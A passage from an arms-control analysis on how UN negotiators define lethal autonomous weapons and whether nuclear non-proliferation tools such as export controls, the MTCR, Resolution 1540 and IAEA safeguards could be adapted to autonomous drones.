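| Text | Functions the machine performs | Effect |
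|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Identify, select and engage, or support these tasks | Could have covered software that only helps with targeting |
| November 2024 | Identify and/or select, and engage | Either of the first two was enough |
| May 2025 | Select and engage | The Chair considered identification a part of selection |
| December 2025 | Identify, select and engage | All three again, even if a human sets the target's parameters |
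| June 2026 | Identify, select and engage | New exclusion for targets that humans have specifically determined |
| September 2026 (adopted) | Capable of identifying, selecting and engaging | Loss of life becomes part of the opening description |

The adopted description begins with "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The June draft required the components to be "functionally integrated". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) interprets the older wording as a test of necessity, so that a component belonged to the system only if the weapon needed it to work. Under that test, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery was not part of the weapon system, because the battery can fire without the data.

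The group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that the new wording has the same meaning and avoids a term that they understood in different ways. Sari is not convinced, because in a modern network one sensor may spot a target, another may confirm it and any of several weapons may fire, and these roles can change with the circumstances. All the parts operate together, so it may not be possible to say in advance which combination is the weapon.

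Sari also argues that "capable" widens the scope considerably. A radar or a data centre could fall within the description merely because it could feed information into an autonomous attack. States might then have to give it the legal review required for new weapons under Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Sari does not think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, but it is unclear whether the group intended it.

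A definition that covers weapons "capable" of attacking without human approval would include a loitering munition whose software has that option, even if its crew always approves the attack. A non-proliferation treaty would need this kind of definition because it has to classify weapons that are in storage. The definition is hard to limit, however, since much ordinary drone hardware would become capable of such attacks after a software update.

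The description joins the three functions with "and", so it covers only machines that perform all of them. France's ambassador, discussing the August draft, pointed out that a weapon is outside the description if a human does the targeting. A manufacturer could therefore avoid the rules by leaving one function to a person, even if the person only presses a button.

"Identify" is also ambiguous, and Sari finds at least five meanings of it in the group's debates. In the weakest sense, a sensor detects that something is there, which almost any guided missile can do. In the sense that now dominates, the machine scans an area and matches what it finds against a stored profile. In the legal sense, somebody judges that the object is a military target that the law permits them to attack, and many lawyers would deny that any machine can do this.

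The phrase about engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life" was added late. A May 2025 draft had defined "lethal" as the capacity to kill a person, but the Chair dropped that definition a few months later. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 draft, did not exclude a weapon from the description just because someone could use it only to injure people or damage objects. Switzerland warned in August 2026 that moving lethality into the opening sentence would cause new disputes about interpretation.

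One foreseeable dispute is whether a drone that hunts radars meets the definition, since it may kill the crew or find the radar unattended. The test is what the system can do, so the drone probably meets the definition in both cases. A drone that can destroy only other drones probably doesn't, which may be sensible.

The closing words require that all this happen "without intervention by a human being operating the system". It is unclear who counts as operating the system, and when. A programmer who wrote the target profile months ago is surely not operating it, but an officer who drew the boundaries of the search area an hour ago might be.

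Negotiators tried to deal with this in a sub-paragraph of the June draft. A weapon could still count as autonomous if a human had determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics, but not if the people planning or carrying out the attack had determined "the specific target or group of targets". Pakistan's delegate objected that this exclusion could defeat the rule. Armed forces usually determine groups of targets by their characteristics, so if "tanks in this district" is a specific group, a munition that searches the district for tanks would not count as autonomous. The ICRC wanted the text to read "group of specific targets", so that each target in the group would have to be specific.

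A munition that circles for hours or days, looking for one particular target, may attack in conditions that its operators never foresaw. Brazil therefore proposed that the exclusion for human-determined targets should apply only if the operators had also determined the time and circumstances of the attack. Turkey insisted that the exclusion remain in full.

### Narrower and wider definitions

The United States uses a broader definition at home than the one it sought in Geneva. The Pentagon's directive does not mention death, while the American delegation wanted the words "with lethal force". The delegation also wanted the text to state that the whole system's integrated functions, not those of any one component, enable it to attack. The American position excludes landmines and booby-traps, which another CCW protocol already covers, and homing missiles that an operator fires expecting them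 to lock on to an intended target.

China's definition would be narrower. Its delegate proposed adding that these weapons are designed to kill people and capable of doing so, and wanted to exclude long-existing conventional weapons that international law already regulates. China also asked the group to delete the sentence about humans who determine potential targets, because it might cover ordinary missiles. A state could use these changes to argue that the definition excludes the Harpy, both because it is an old weapon and because it is designed to destroy radars.

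Russia agreed that death must be part of the definition and proposed the words "causing death to a person", which would leave out attacks that damage only infrastructure. But it asked the group to cover weapons whose sensors, command links and warheads are in separate units, as well as those that carry everything in one device.

The July 2026 strike on Zaporizhzhia, in which three people died, shows how the choice of wording could decide whether a weapon is covered. If the Ukrainian reconstruction is right, the drone's software was looking for propane tanks. Under China's wording, the drone's makers could say they designed it to destroy fuel tanks. The adopted wording fits the strike better, because an attack on a petrol station plainly can result in loss of life. But an operator had chosen the petrol station. Under the June exclusion, the drone is autonomous if its target was the tank but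 may not be if its target was the station, and the draft gives no way to decide which was the target.

The ICRC has the widest definition, which covers any weapon that selects and engages one or more targets without human intervention. The weapon need not be lethal, use new technology or use machine learning, so the definition includes many air-defence systems that navies have used for decades. The ICRC can accept this breadth because it does not want to ban everything the definition covers. Its August 2026 working paper, described in ICRC (2026), recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons that target humans directly. It recommends that the rest be used only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and not against objects such as a bridge that an army happens to be using.

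A non-proliferation treaty could borrow this structure, with a broad definition for weapons that states must declare and a much narrower one for weapons that most states must forgo. India would still object. Its delegate pointed out that the components mentioned in paragraph 25 are not weapons in themselves and have more civilian uses than military ones, and asked for language to protect civilian research.

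### Three systems under the 2026 wording

Read literally, the adopted definition covers the Phalanx ship gun in its automatic mode. The gun is a weapon with components operating together. It is capable of killing because it can fire at military aircraft as well as at incoming missiles, which carry no crew. The sailors who switch it on do not choose which missile it will hit.

Britain might disagree. It argued in 2018 that such guns detect targets that match an operator's parameters but do not select them by their own reasoning. Someone could also argue that "every missile approaching this ship" is a specific group of targets, so the June exclusion applies. There are good practical reasons to treat these guns leniently. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, points out that their operators are close by and can switch them off, and that their target profiles are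 simple enough for an operator to understand what might trigger them.

An NPT-style treaty would almost have to define the weapon leniently. More than twenty states besides the United States have adopted the Phalanx. If the definition covered it, each of these states would have to be a permitted holder or give up a defence against missiles. The drafts of December 2025 and June 2026 left room to exclude certain types of weapon later, but a treaty that limited possession would have to make those exclusions before it opened for signature.

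As currently used, a drone with terminal guidance does not meet the definition, because its operator identifies and selects the target before the software takes over. The June exclusion supports this reading. Sari notes that a homing weapon changes category if its operators widen the settings so that it may attack any member of a class of targets within an area. The 2026 wording leaves unclear whether a drone is already "capable" if it has the camera and computer needed to do this but not yet the software. This is probably the most serious gap for a non-proliferation treaty, because Russia and Ukraine both use terminal guidance on a large scale.

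The last case is a database that combines phone records, images and other intelligence, and passes the names of suspected fighters to a human, who decides whether to order a strike. Sari distinguishes such decision-support systems from weapons because they don't engage anyone. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reached the same conclusion about an earlier draft. UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* likewise describes AI as only assisting when it draws an operator's attention to objects but can't respond to them.

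On its own, then, the database does not qualify. The answer is less clear if the database sends its output straight to an armed drone that can attack without approval. The two then operate together, and on Sari's reading of the adopted wording, the database may become part of a weapon system. The wording also has no test for cases where a human approves each name after a few seconds' thought.

### Human control as a legal standard

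Many states would answer this last problem with a separate rule on human control. The December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", so that the use of autonomous weapons complies with international law. It listed measures that states should take:

- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks
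- no significant change to the mission by the machine itself, including through learning during the mission
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism that makes it destroy or disable itself
- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects

Delegates argued about the meaning of "context-appropriate" in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025), and by 2026 the group had dropped it and was discussing "control and human judgment". Britain preferred the new wording because people, not machines, exercise judgment and answer for breaches of the law. Turkey wanted the text to state that control need not be constant or direct, and worried about weapons that must finish a mission after jamming cuts the radio link.

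The adopted report requires control and human judgment and specifies how people exercise them, as in den Bosch explained a week later in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Russia said that each state should decide on the forms and methods of control. If so, all states would share the requirement, but its content would vary between them. Austria complained that a few delegations had important paragraphs deleted at the last minute, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also finds that the final report does not fully reflect the progress made.

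Existing law already requires some human judgment, though lawyers disagree about when. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. According to Sari, the ICRC suggests that operators must complete this check before they launch an autonomous weapon. Sari argues that they can't, because the duty concerns the actual person or object that the weapon will hit, which nobody knows until the machine has found it. On this view, part of the verification has to happen after launch, and the machine may have to do some of it. The same problem affects the rule against excessive civilian harm, since an officer cannot fully weigh the harm from attacking a target that nobody has yet identified.

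These standards may well restrain how armies fight, but they would work poorly for deciding who may own a weapon. The same drone could comply with the December measures if its operators confined it to one field for ten minutes, and violate them if they let it search a town for a day. A customs officer or inspector who examined the drone beforehand could not tell which use its owner intended.

A non-proliferation treaty needs a test that governments can apply before anyone uses the weapon. Trager's focus on large swarms suggests one such test, a limit on how many drones may attack together without individual operators. Any number would be somewhat arbitrary, and a group of six like the one over Zaporizhzhia would probably fall below it. The NPT's cut-off date was also somewhat arbitrary and has held for more than fifty years, but a state could cross a drone limit, unlike that date, by updating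 its software.

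## Controlling ingredients and exports

A state cannot build a nuclear bomb without highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Neither exists in nature in useful amounts, so the state has to make the material or get it from another producer. The nuclear regime can therefore work by controlling these materials. A treaty on autonomous weapons could work the same way only if those weapons also depended on an ingredient that few suppliers could provide.

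### From ore to bomb

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 5% or less, while weapons usually contain uranium enriched to more than 90%, according to Friess, Kütt and colleagues in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*. The IAEA treats uranium enriched to 20% or more as directly usable in a weapon. That threshold is partly a convention, because in theory uranium enriched to a little over 10% could also make a practical weapon. Plutonium forms in a reactor when uranium-238, the more common isotope, absorbs neutrons. A reprocessing plant then separates the plutonium chemically from the spent fuel.

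The IAEA plans its inspections around "significant quantities". A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For uranium enriched to less than 20%, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, because the state would have to enrich the uranium further.

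The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb. The work would take seven to ten days from plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks from pure compounds such as oxides, one to three months from spent fuel, and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs.

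A bomb can be made with less than a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, as Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. The US Department of Energy's own figure for plutonium is 4 kg, half the IAEA's. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect plutonium about twice as often, and its budget is already tight. The thresholds therefore reflect money and politics as well as physics.

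Turning mined uranium into a bomb takes several steps that few countries can perform. Seventeen countries produced uranium in 2023, according to USGS's *Uranium* (2026), but only five plants in the world convert it into the gas that centrifuges need. SIPRI lists 23 significant enrichment plants in 14 states, and 19 of them, in 11 states, were operating in 2025. Eight states had a working reprocessing plant.

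Other governments can intervene at each step. They can refuse to sell uranium, centrifuge parts or reactors, and they can insist on inspecting the plants. They can also attack the plants, which are large enough to be easy to find and hit. Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and again in early 2026, and SIPRI now lists the status of Iran's enrichment plants as uncertain.

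A single civilian enrichment plant could supply a large weapons programme, but there are few enough of these plants for inspectors to watch. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Producing one significant quantity of uranium at 90% takes about 5,400 units and 6 tonnes of natural uranium, if the plant leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its waste. SIPRI estimates the capacity of Pakistan's military plant at Kahuta at 30,000 to 45,000 units a year, enough for one significant quantity every six to nine weeks. Germany's civilian plant at Gronau has a capacity of 3.6 million units a year. In principle it could produce the same quantity in about 13 hours, although its operators would first have to rearrange the centrifuges.

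Analysts also know roughly where the existing material is. At the start of 2025, the world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium, according to *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) by IPFM, an independent group of nuclear experts. States without nuclear weapons held only about 4 tonnes of the uranium, all of it under safeguards. The accounting is much looser for states allowed to have nuclear weapons. Friess and colleagues estimate that Russia has 672 tonnes of weapons uranium, with an uncertainty of 120 tonnes either way, which is more than 4,000 significant quantities.

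India, Pakistan and North Korea all built nuclear weapons despite supply controls, but the controls made their programmes slower and more expensive, and gave other governments time to notice them.

### The parts of an autonomous drone

A small attack drone that can recognise targets has six main parts. The prices below are order-of-magnitude estimates for the kind of quadcopter both armies use in Ukraine.

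| Part | Rough price | Suppliers | Prospects for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airframe | Tens of dollars | Any workshop that can cut plywood, foam or carbon fibre | Very poor |
| Motors, with batteries and flight controller | Tens of dollars each | Mostly Chinese factories | Moderate while China dominates |
| Camera | Tens of dollars | Makers of phones, toys and security cameras | Very poor |
| Chip for recognising targets | A few hundred dollars or less | Nvidia and makers of phone processors, among others | Poor |
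| Software | Almost nothing to copy | Armies, companies and open-source programmers | Very poor once released |
| Explosive | Low for an army | Armies and arms manufacturers | Good against civilians, poor against states |

A small, remotely piloted drone without a target-recognition computer costs a few hundred dollars. Ukraine's defence ministry said in early 2025 that it planned to buy about 4.5 million of them that year. No supplier group could track components that factories make in such numbers, mostly for civilian customers.

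None of the six parts is scarce in the way plutonium is, but the supply of one group, the motors and electronics, is concentrated. China is the world's main drone producer and dominates the leisure and commercial market, according to *China anunță reguli mai stricte privind exportul de drone cu dublă utilizare*, an AFP report in Moldova Suverană. China also makes about 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets, which small electric motors need.

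The Chinese government has started to use this position. On 19 October 2026 it announced new export rules, which took effect on 18 November. According to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026), exporters now need a licence for certain autopilots, engines and complete aircraft, and for some of the technology to develop or produce them. The rules also cover software that meets specified technical thresholds, according to DIGITIMES's *China tightens drone export controls, extending restrictions to critical components, technologies* (2026). The controlled items are fairly close to the list of parts that a non-proliferation treaty would need.

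It is much less clear that China would use such a list to support a treaty. On 5 August 2026 it ordered strict case-by-case reviews of drones and key components bound for the United States, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026). The commerce ministry gave non-proliferation as a reason, but AFP describes the measure as a response to American trade sanctions. A treaty that relied on Chinese export licences would also give Beijing a say over every other country's drone supply.

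Other governments are already trying to escape that dependence. ABC News' *Trump signs proclamations imposing new drone tariffs* (2026) reports that on 13 August the United States imposed tariffs on imported drones and their parts, citing a threat to national security. The general rate is 100% for drones of 25 kg or more and 25% for smaller ones and for components, with lower rates for several allies, according to CPM Defence Network's *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* (2026). The US commerce secretary may also start a programme to bring production to America. If such policies succeed, more countries will make motors and autopilots, and China will lose much of its ability to restrict them.

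Advanced chips may be easier to control because few factories can make them, but autonomous weapons don't always need them. Recognising a vehicle in a camera image takes far less computing power than running a large language model, and many phone processors can do it. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia used an Nvidia computer sold for civilian robotics. To keep such computers out of weapons, a government would have to license a product that universities, factories and hobbyists buy every day.

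Making an AI weapon reliable is harder than getting any of its parts. The National Interest calls it almost trivial to build a simple one, and mentions online instructions for a paintball gun that aims itself. But building one that works reliably on a battlefield takes good training data, skilled engineers and a lot of testing. An army under pressure may still deploy an unreliable weapon, and one may be enough for a group that wants to frighten civilians.

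### Simple drones and large swarms

Trager's distinction between simple drones and large coordinated swarms is useful for considering which weapons could be affected by supply controls. His hope of controlling swarms is based largely on the amount of hardware they need.

The argument about hardware looks weaker now than when he made it in 2022. Suppose a drone costs $500 and its computer another $300. A swarm of 1,000 would cost $800,000, a small fraction of the price of one large American attack drone. Ukraine planned to buy enough drones in 2025 for 4,500 swarms of this size. Many middle-sized states, and perhaps some armed groups, could afford the parts.

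Coordination is probably the harder problem. The drones have to share information while an enemy jams their radios, divide up the targets and carry on after losses. Developers would need to test this by flying many drones at once, which is difficult to do in secret. The National Interest makes a similar point about a hypothetical autonomous fighter jet. Its developers would need test ranges, factories, experts and trained crews, which foreign intelligence services could look for. They might also need chips hardened against radiation, which other governments could intercept. Other governments would have fewer such chances to detect or obstruct a swarm programme, because small drones need no runway and can use ordinary chips.

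Once someone has solved the coordination problem, the solution may leak. A spy could smuggle the software out on a hard drive, or an enemy could recover it from a crashed drone. The National Interest adds that software written for one aircraft may be useless in another. This would help contain the control system of an advanced fighter, but would do less to stop the spread of software for swarms of small quadcopters, which tend to have similar parts.

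Trager warns that if even one powerful state enables the spread of these weapons, they will spread widely. In CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*, he is also sceptical of "grand visions for what export restrictions can do". According to the article, President Truman expected the Soviet Union to need decades to build an atomic bomb, and China built nuclear weapons despite export controls. On this evidence, controls might delay swarms by some years, mainly by slowing the engineering.

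### How the supplier groups work

Three informal groups coordinate most of the relevant export controls. Their members apply the agreed rules through national laws. Unlike the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, the groups' rules are not binding under international law.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group began after India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The group's first control list covers goods made specially for nuclear work, such as reactors and enrichment equipment. Members normally sell these to a state without nuclear weapons only if it accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities, though they made an exception for India in 2008. The second list covers dual-use goods such as special alloys and precise machine tools. If one member refuses a sale, the others have agreed not to approve essentially the same sale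 without consulting it.

Export controls on nuclear equipment work reasonably well because the goods are unusual and have few customers. An order for a particular grade of very strong steel tube might make an exporter suspicious, but an order for 10,000 small electric motors could come from a toy company.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996 and has 42 members, covers conventional arms and many dual-use goods. Members keep common lists and tell each other about some of their sales and refusals, but each decides for itself what to export. Changes to the lists require consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block new entries. China has never joined. Members that want to control a new technology quickly have increasingly done so outside the group.

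Wassenaar's list covers small drones that can operate beyond the pilot's sight for at least an hour, or for at least 30 minutes if they can also take off in strong gusts. In August 2026 the United States dropped the gust condition from its own rules and raised the flight time that triggers national-security controls from 30 minutes to three hours. CPM Defence Network explains that hobbyists can now obtain much of the technology, so the old limits no longer matched the market. The United States also tightened controls on exports to certain countries, particularly those under sanctions or embargoes.

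China's October rules also use a flight time of three hours as one of their thresholds. *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that the rules tighten controls on some riskier items while simplifying exports of products now common in civilian life. Most small quadcopters fly for less than an hour. Two of the states that a non-proliferation treaty would most need to enforce it have therefore chosen a threshold far above the flight time of the drones that are easiest to turn into autonomous weapons.

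### Three drones under the missile regime

The United States and six other countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), the regime aims to limit missiles and drones that could deliver nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It divides goods into two categories. Category I includes complete drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Members should nearly always refuse to export these, and should never export the factories to make them. Category II includes other drones with a range of at least 300 km, whatever their payload, along with many components. Members have more freedom to approve these exports.

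The founders based these thresholds on nuclear weapons. A fairly crude nuclear warhead weighed about 500 kg, and a missile would have to travel 300 km in a compact theatre of war. The table compares three drones with the thresholds, using approximate public figures.

| Drone | Range | Payload | Result under the regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper, a large American armed drone | 1,850 km | 1,700 kg | Category I: members should nearly always refuse |
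| Shahed-136, an Iranian one-way attack drone | 1,000–2,500 km | 40–50 kg | Category II: members decide case by case |
| Small quadcopter with an explosive | 10–20 km | 1–3 kg | No control on the complete drone |

The Reaper easily exceeds both thresholds. The Shahed exceeds only the range threshold, so it falls in the more lenient category, although Russia has bombed Ukrainian cities with Shaheds and its own copies for years. The regime did not prevent Iran from supplying them, since Iran is not a member. Russia is a member, but the rules restrict only what members sell, so Russia could buy them. The quadcopter meets neither threshold, and neither would a short-range Molniya like the one that struck Zaporizhzhia.

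Software that let the drone choose its own targets would not change any of these results, because it would affect neither range nor payload. One MTCR entry does mention autonomous flight. It covers drones with large spraying systems that could spread chemical or biological agents, but it also covers spraying drones that a human flies beyond the pilot's sight. To adapt the MTCR to autonomous weapons, negotiators would need a new test based on what the software can do, not just different range and payload limits. Customs officers could not apply that test by reading a label.

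The regime's catch-all rule would be more useful. Members must require a licence even for an unlisted product if they have told the exporter that it may help to deliver nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. A treaty could similarly require a licence for any camera, motor or computer that a buyer probably intends for an autonomous weapon. This would avoid long lists of ordinary parts, but it would depend on intelligence about the buyer and would rarely catch a purchase made through several resellers.

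### Washington loosens its own rules

The United States has spent almost a decade relaxing its application of the MTCR to drones. From 2017 it asked the other members to change the rules, arguing that foreign competitors were taking business from American manufacturers. The other members did not agree, so in July 2020 the Trump administration decided unilaterally to treat selected Category I drones as Category II if they could not fly faster than 800 km/h. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* notes that this applied to aircraft such as the Reaper and the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone. The Biden administration kept the policy.

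In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports much as it reviews those of crewed fighter aircraft. According to Reuters (2025), this removed the strong presumption of refusal and opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s. But the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* reports that the United States was not selling or donating large drones to Ukraine at the time, because it feared that Russia might capture the technology.

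In January 2026 the commerce department made it simpler to export American drones to trusted allies and partners. In August a White House strategy for the defence industry left open the possibility of further loosening missile-technology limits, according to *白宫：美国拟简化对盟国的武器出口* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Under the same strategy, Washington will try to keep advanced military technology from potential adversaries.

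The case for these changes is reasonable. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* argues that supplying allies with more capable American drones and missiles is part of the solution to today's security problems, and calls for more radical reform of the regime. Press reports and outside experts say that China and the United Arab Emirates, both non-members, export Category I drones. If so, American restraint may simply have led customers to buy from other countries.

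The Washington Institute (2025) welcomed the 2025 decision but noted that it lacked clear principles on which drones may go to whom. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that looser rules for drones could set a precedent for looser rules on ballistic and cruise missiles. The Congressional Research Service considers the effect on proliferation uncertain.

For autonomous weapons, the episode weakens the idea that states allowed to have a weapon will reliably keep it from others. The United States helped found the MTCR and gained a great deal from it, but reinterpreted the rules once they began to hurt its trade and diplomacy. Ukraine might be more restrained for a while. *Blacklists, corruption and frontline needs* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the country has been wary of letting its arms makers sell abroad after years of struggling to equip its own soldiers.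 That reason for restraint would disappear once Ukraine had enough weapons for its own forces.

### Advanced chips and AI models

In October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them. CyberScoop's article explains that the ban targets computing power because governments can hardly control the other two things advanced AI needs, data and algorithms. Chips are easier to control because one company, Nvidia, dominates the market for the most powerful ones. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which make chips or essential equipment, supported the controls. These controls are probably the nearest equivalent in AI to control over uranium enrichment plants.

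American policy has since become less strict. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved customers in China the H200, a more powerful chip than it had previously been allowed to sell there. According to *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026), his administration had also significantly relaxed controls on AI exports to the United Arab Emirates by August 2026, and it was unclear what the United States had received in return. The chip supply is still concentrated enough to control, but the US government increasingly treats access to chips as something to trade.

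Even strict chip controls would have little effect on the drones now in use, because the controls apply to processors for data centres, where companies train and run very large models. A small model that recognises vehicles can run on a cheap computer, and developers can train it on hardware that is easy to buy. The controls would matter more for software that plans operations across a whole front, or for future swarms that rely on very capable models. Lennart Heim, who was studying computing power at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, told CyberScoop in 2023 that better algorithms let developers get more capability from less computing power. If so, any fixed limit on chips would gradually lose its effect.

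The companies that make AI models are suppliers too. In 2026 Anthropic sought assurances from the Pentagon that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, arguing that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In the nuclear field, governments impose limits on companies and foreign buyers, but here a company sought to limit its own government, which could turn to other suppliers.

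### Keeping the weapons from armed groups

States that disagree about their own weapons may still agree that terrorists should not have them. The UN Security Council acted on this common interest in April 2004 by passing Resolution 1540, shortly after a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan was exposed. The resolution binds every UN member, including those that never joined the NPT. States must not help non-state groups get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them. They must also make such activity a crime, keep sensitive materials secure, and control their borders and exports. A committee collects national reports and helps match states that need assistance with those that offer it, but it cannot punish anyone.

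The resolution counts unmanned systems as a means of delivery only if they are specially designed to carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It therefore doesn't cover a drone that finds its own target and carries an ordinary explosive. The Council could pass a similar resolution on autonomous weapons. It would bind all states at once, without ratification, and would not require a list of permitted holders. The five permanent members could support it without giving up any weapons.

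Governments that arm groups abroad would be the main political obstacle. Iran, for example, has supplied drones and drone technology to the Houthi movement in Yemen. Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or organisation not acting under the lawful authority of any state, and a sponsor could try to exploit that wording. Permanent members of the Security Council could also use their vetoes to protect their allies.

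In *Beyond Deadlock* (2022), the philosopher Maciej Zając makes the most detailed proposal for national laws. He would prohibit non-state groups from developing, owning, trading or using autonomous weapons, with penalties like those for illegal high explosives. He would add a moratorium on making the weapons below a certain size, since anyone could smuggle one as small as a penknife. He thinks these measures would attract wide agreement, and criticises campaigners who would delay them in the hope of winning a complete ban.

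Zając acknowledges that such laws could not keep crude weapons out of reach. He thinks a terrorist organisation, or even one person, could already strap a time bomb to an autonomous delivery drone using parts from ordinary shops. Computer Weekly's *Autonomous weapons systems defy rigid attempts at arms control* also says that the internet and global trade have made it easier for armed groups to get dual-use technology. It favours non-binding norms and understandings between states, but these would do little to restrain a group that ignores the law.

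Zając's delivery drone also shows a problem with a law aimed only at autonomous weapons. It flies to a location a person chose and explodes at a set time. Because it does not identify or select a target, it would not count as an autonomous weapon under the definition used here. Zając therefore proposes making it a serious offence to arm any drone or robot privately. Police could enforce that law without examining the software, and before an attack they could arrest someone who had both the drone and the explosive. A treaty between states could not use the same rule, because armies need to arm drones.

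## Checking compliance

Export controls can slow a weapons programme, but they can't show whether a government is keeping its promises. In the nuclear field, the IAEA's safeguards check this. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), in 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 on-site verifications in 191 states, collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals. These safeguards track a physical material that takes time to turn into a weapon, whereas autonomy may be only a setting in a drone's software.

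### How nuclear safeguards work

A state without nuclear weapons first declares which of its facilities hold nuclear material. It may leave out mines, ore mills and certain waste sites. It also gives the IAEA floor plans and other design information, which inspectors compare with the building during and after construction. This helps them decide where to measure and makes it harder to build hiding places into a plant.

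Operators keep accounts of the nuclear material that arrives, leaves and remains, and the state reports the figures. Inspectors then count containers, weigh them, measure their radiation and send samples to a laboratory. If a state took a lot of material from a few containers, quick, rough measurements of many containers would probably reveal it. If it took a little from each of many containers, inspectors would need more precise measurements, which they make on a random selection of containers. The IAEA's glossary also lists subtler tricks, such as replacing real fuel with dummies, or borrowing material from another plant for an inspection.

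Mauricio Baker points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that even a false declaration helps inspectors, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove than a vague one. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral, and said it was for shielding radiotherapy rooms in hospitals. But the shipping documents gave its purpose as acid filtration. The IAEA eventually concluded that a building Israel had bombed in Syria was very likely an undeclared reactor.

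Inspectors can't stay at every plant, so they put tamper-evident seals on containers and install cameras. If the seal is intact and the camera shows nobody opened the store, the last count of the material inside still holds. After the American and Israeli attacks on Iran, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi said inspectors would first check whether their seals were intact and whether any material was missing (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*).

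These measures cover only the places a state has declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, governments learned that Iraq had come close to making a bomb, partly in secret buildings next to ones the IAEA was inspecting. They responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement. It requires states to report some activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuges, and lets inspectors visit many more places. By June 2025, 144 states had a protocol in force, according to the IAEA.

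The protocol also lets inspectors ask to take environmental samples almost anywhere in the country. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory checks the cloth for particles of nuclear material. The agency found particles of processed uranium at three suspected sites in Iran, and Iran struggled to explain them.

| Measure | What it can detect | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration and accounts | Figures that contradict one another or other records | When the agency compares them |
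| Regular inspections | Missing or substituted material | Goal of one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel, a year for low-enriched uranium |
| Seals and cameras | Access to stored material between visits | At the next check, or sooner if the state allows remote transmission |
| Environmental samples | Traces of undeclared work | After laboratory analysis |
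| Additional Protocol visits | Undeclared sites and activities | Usually 24 hours' notice, once the agency knows where to look |

The inspection goals, which come from an IAEA training presentation, roughly match the time a state would need to turn each material into a bomb.

The hardest part of checking compliance is knowing where to look. Baker finds that the IAEA depends on tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites and has no equally thorough method of its own. For 2024, the IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states with both agreements. It was still evaluating whether 61 of the others had undeclared material or activities.

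The agency also needs the state to let its inspectors in. It estimates that before the conflict Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which is about ten significant quantities if all of it was at that level. By late June 2026 Iran had not told the agency how much had survived the attacks or where it was. In November Iran said that discussions on monitoring could not proceed while it was under threat of attack, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). An army at war would object even more strongly to inspectors examining the drones it was using.

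### Why inspecting drones in advance would fail

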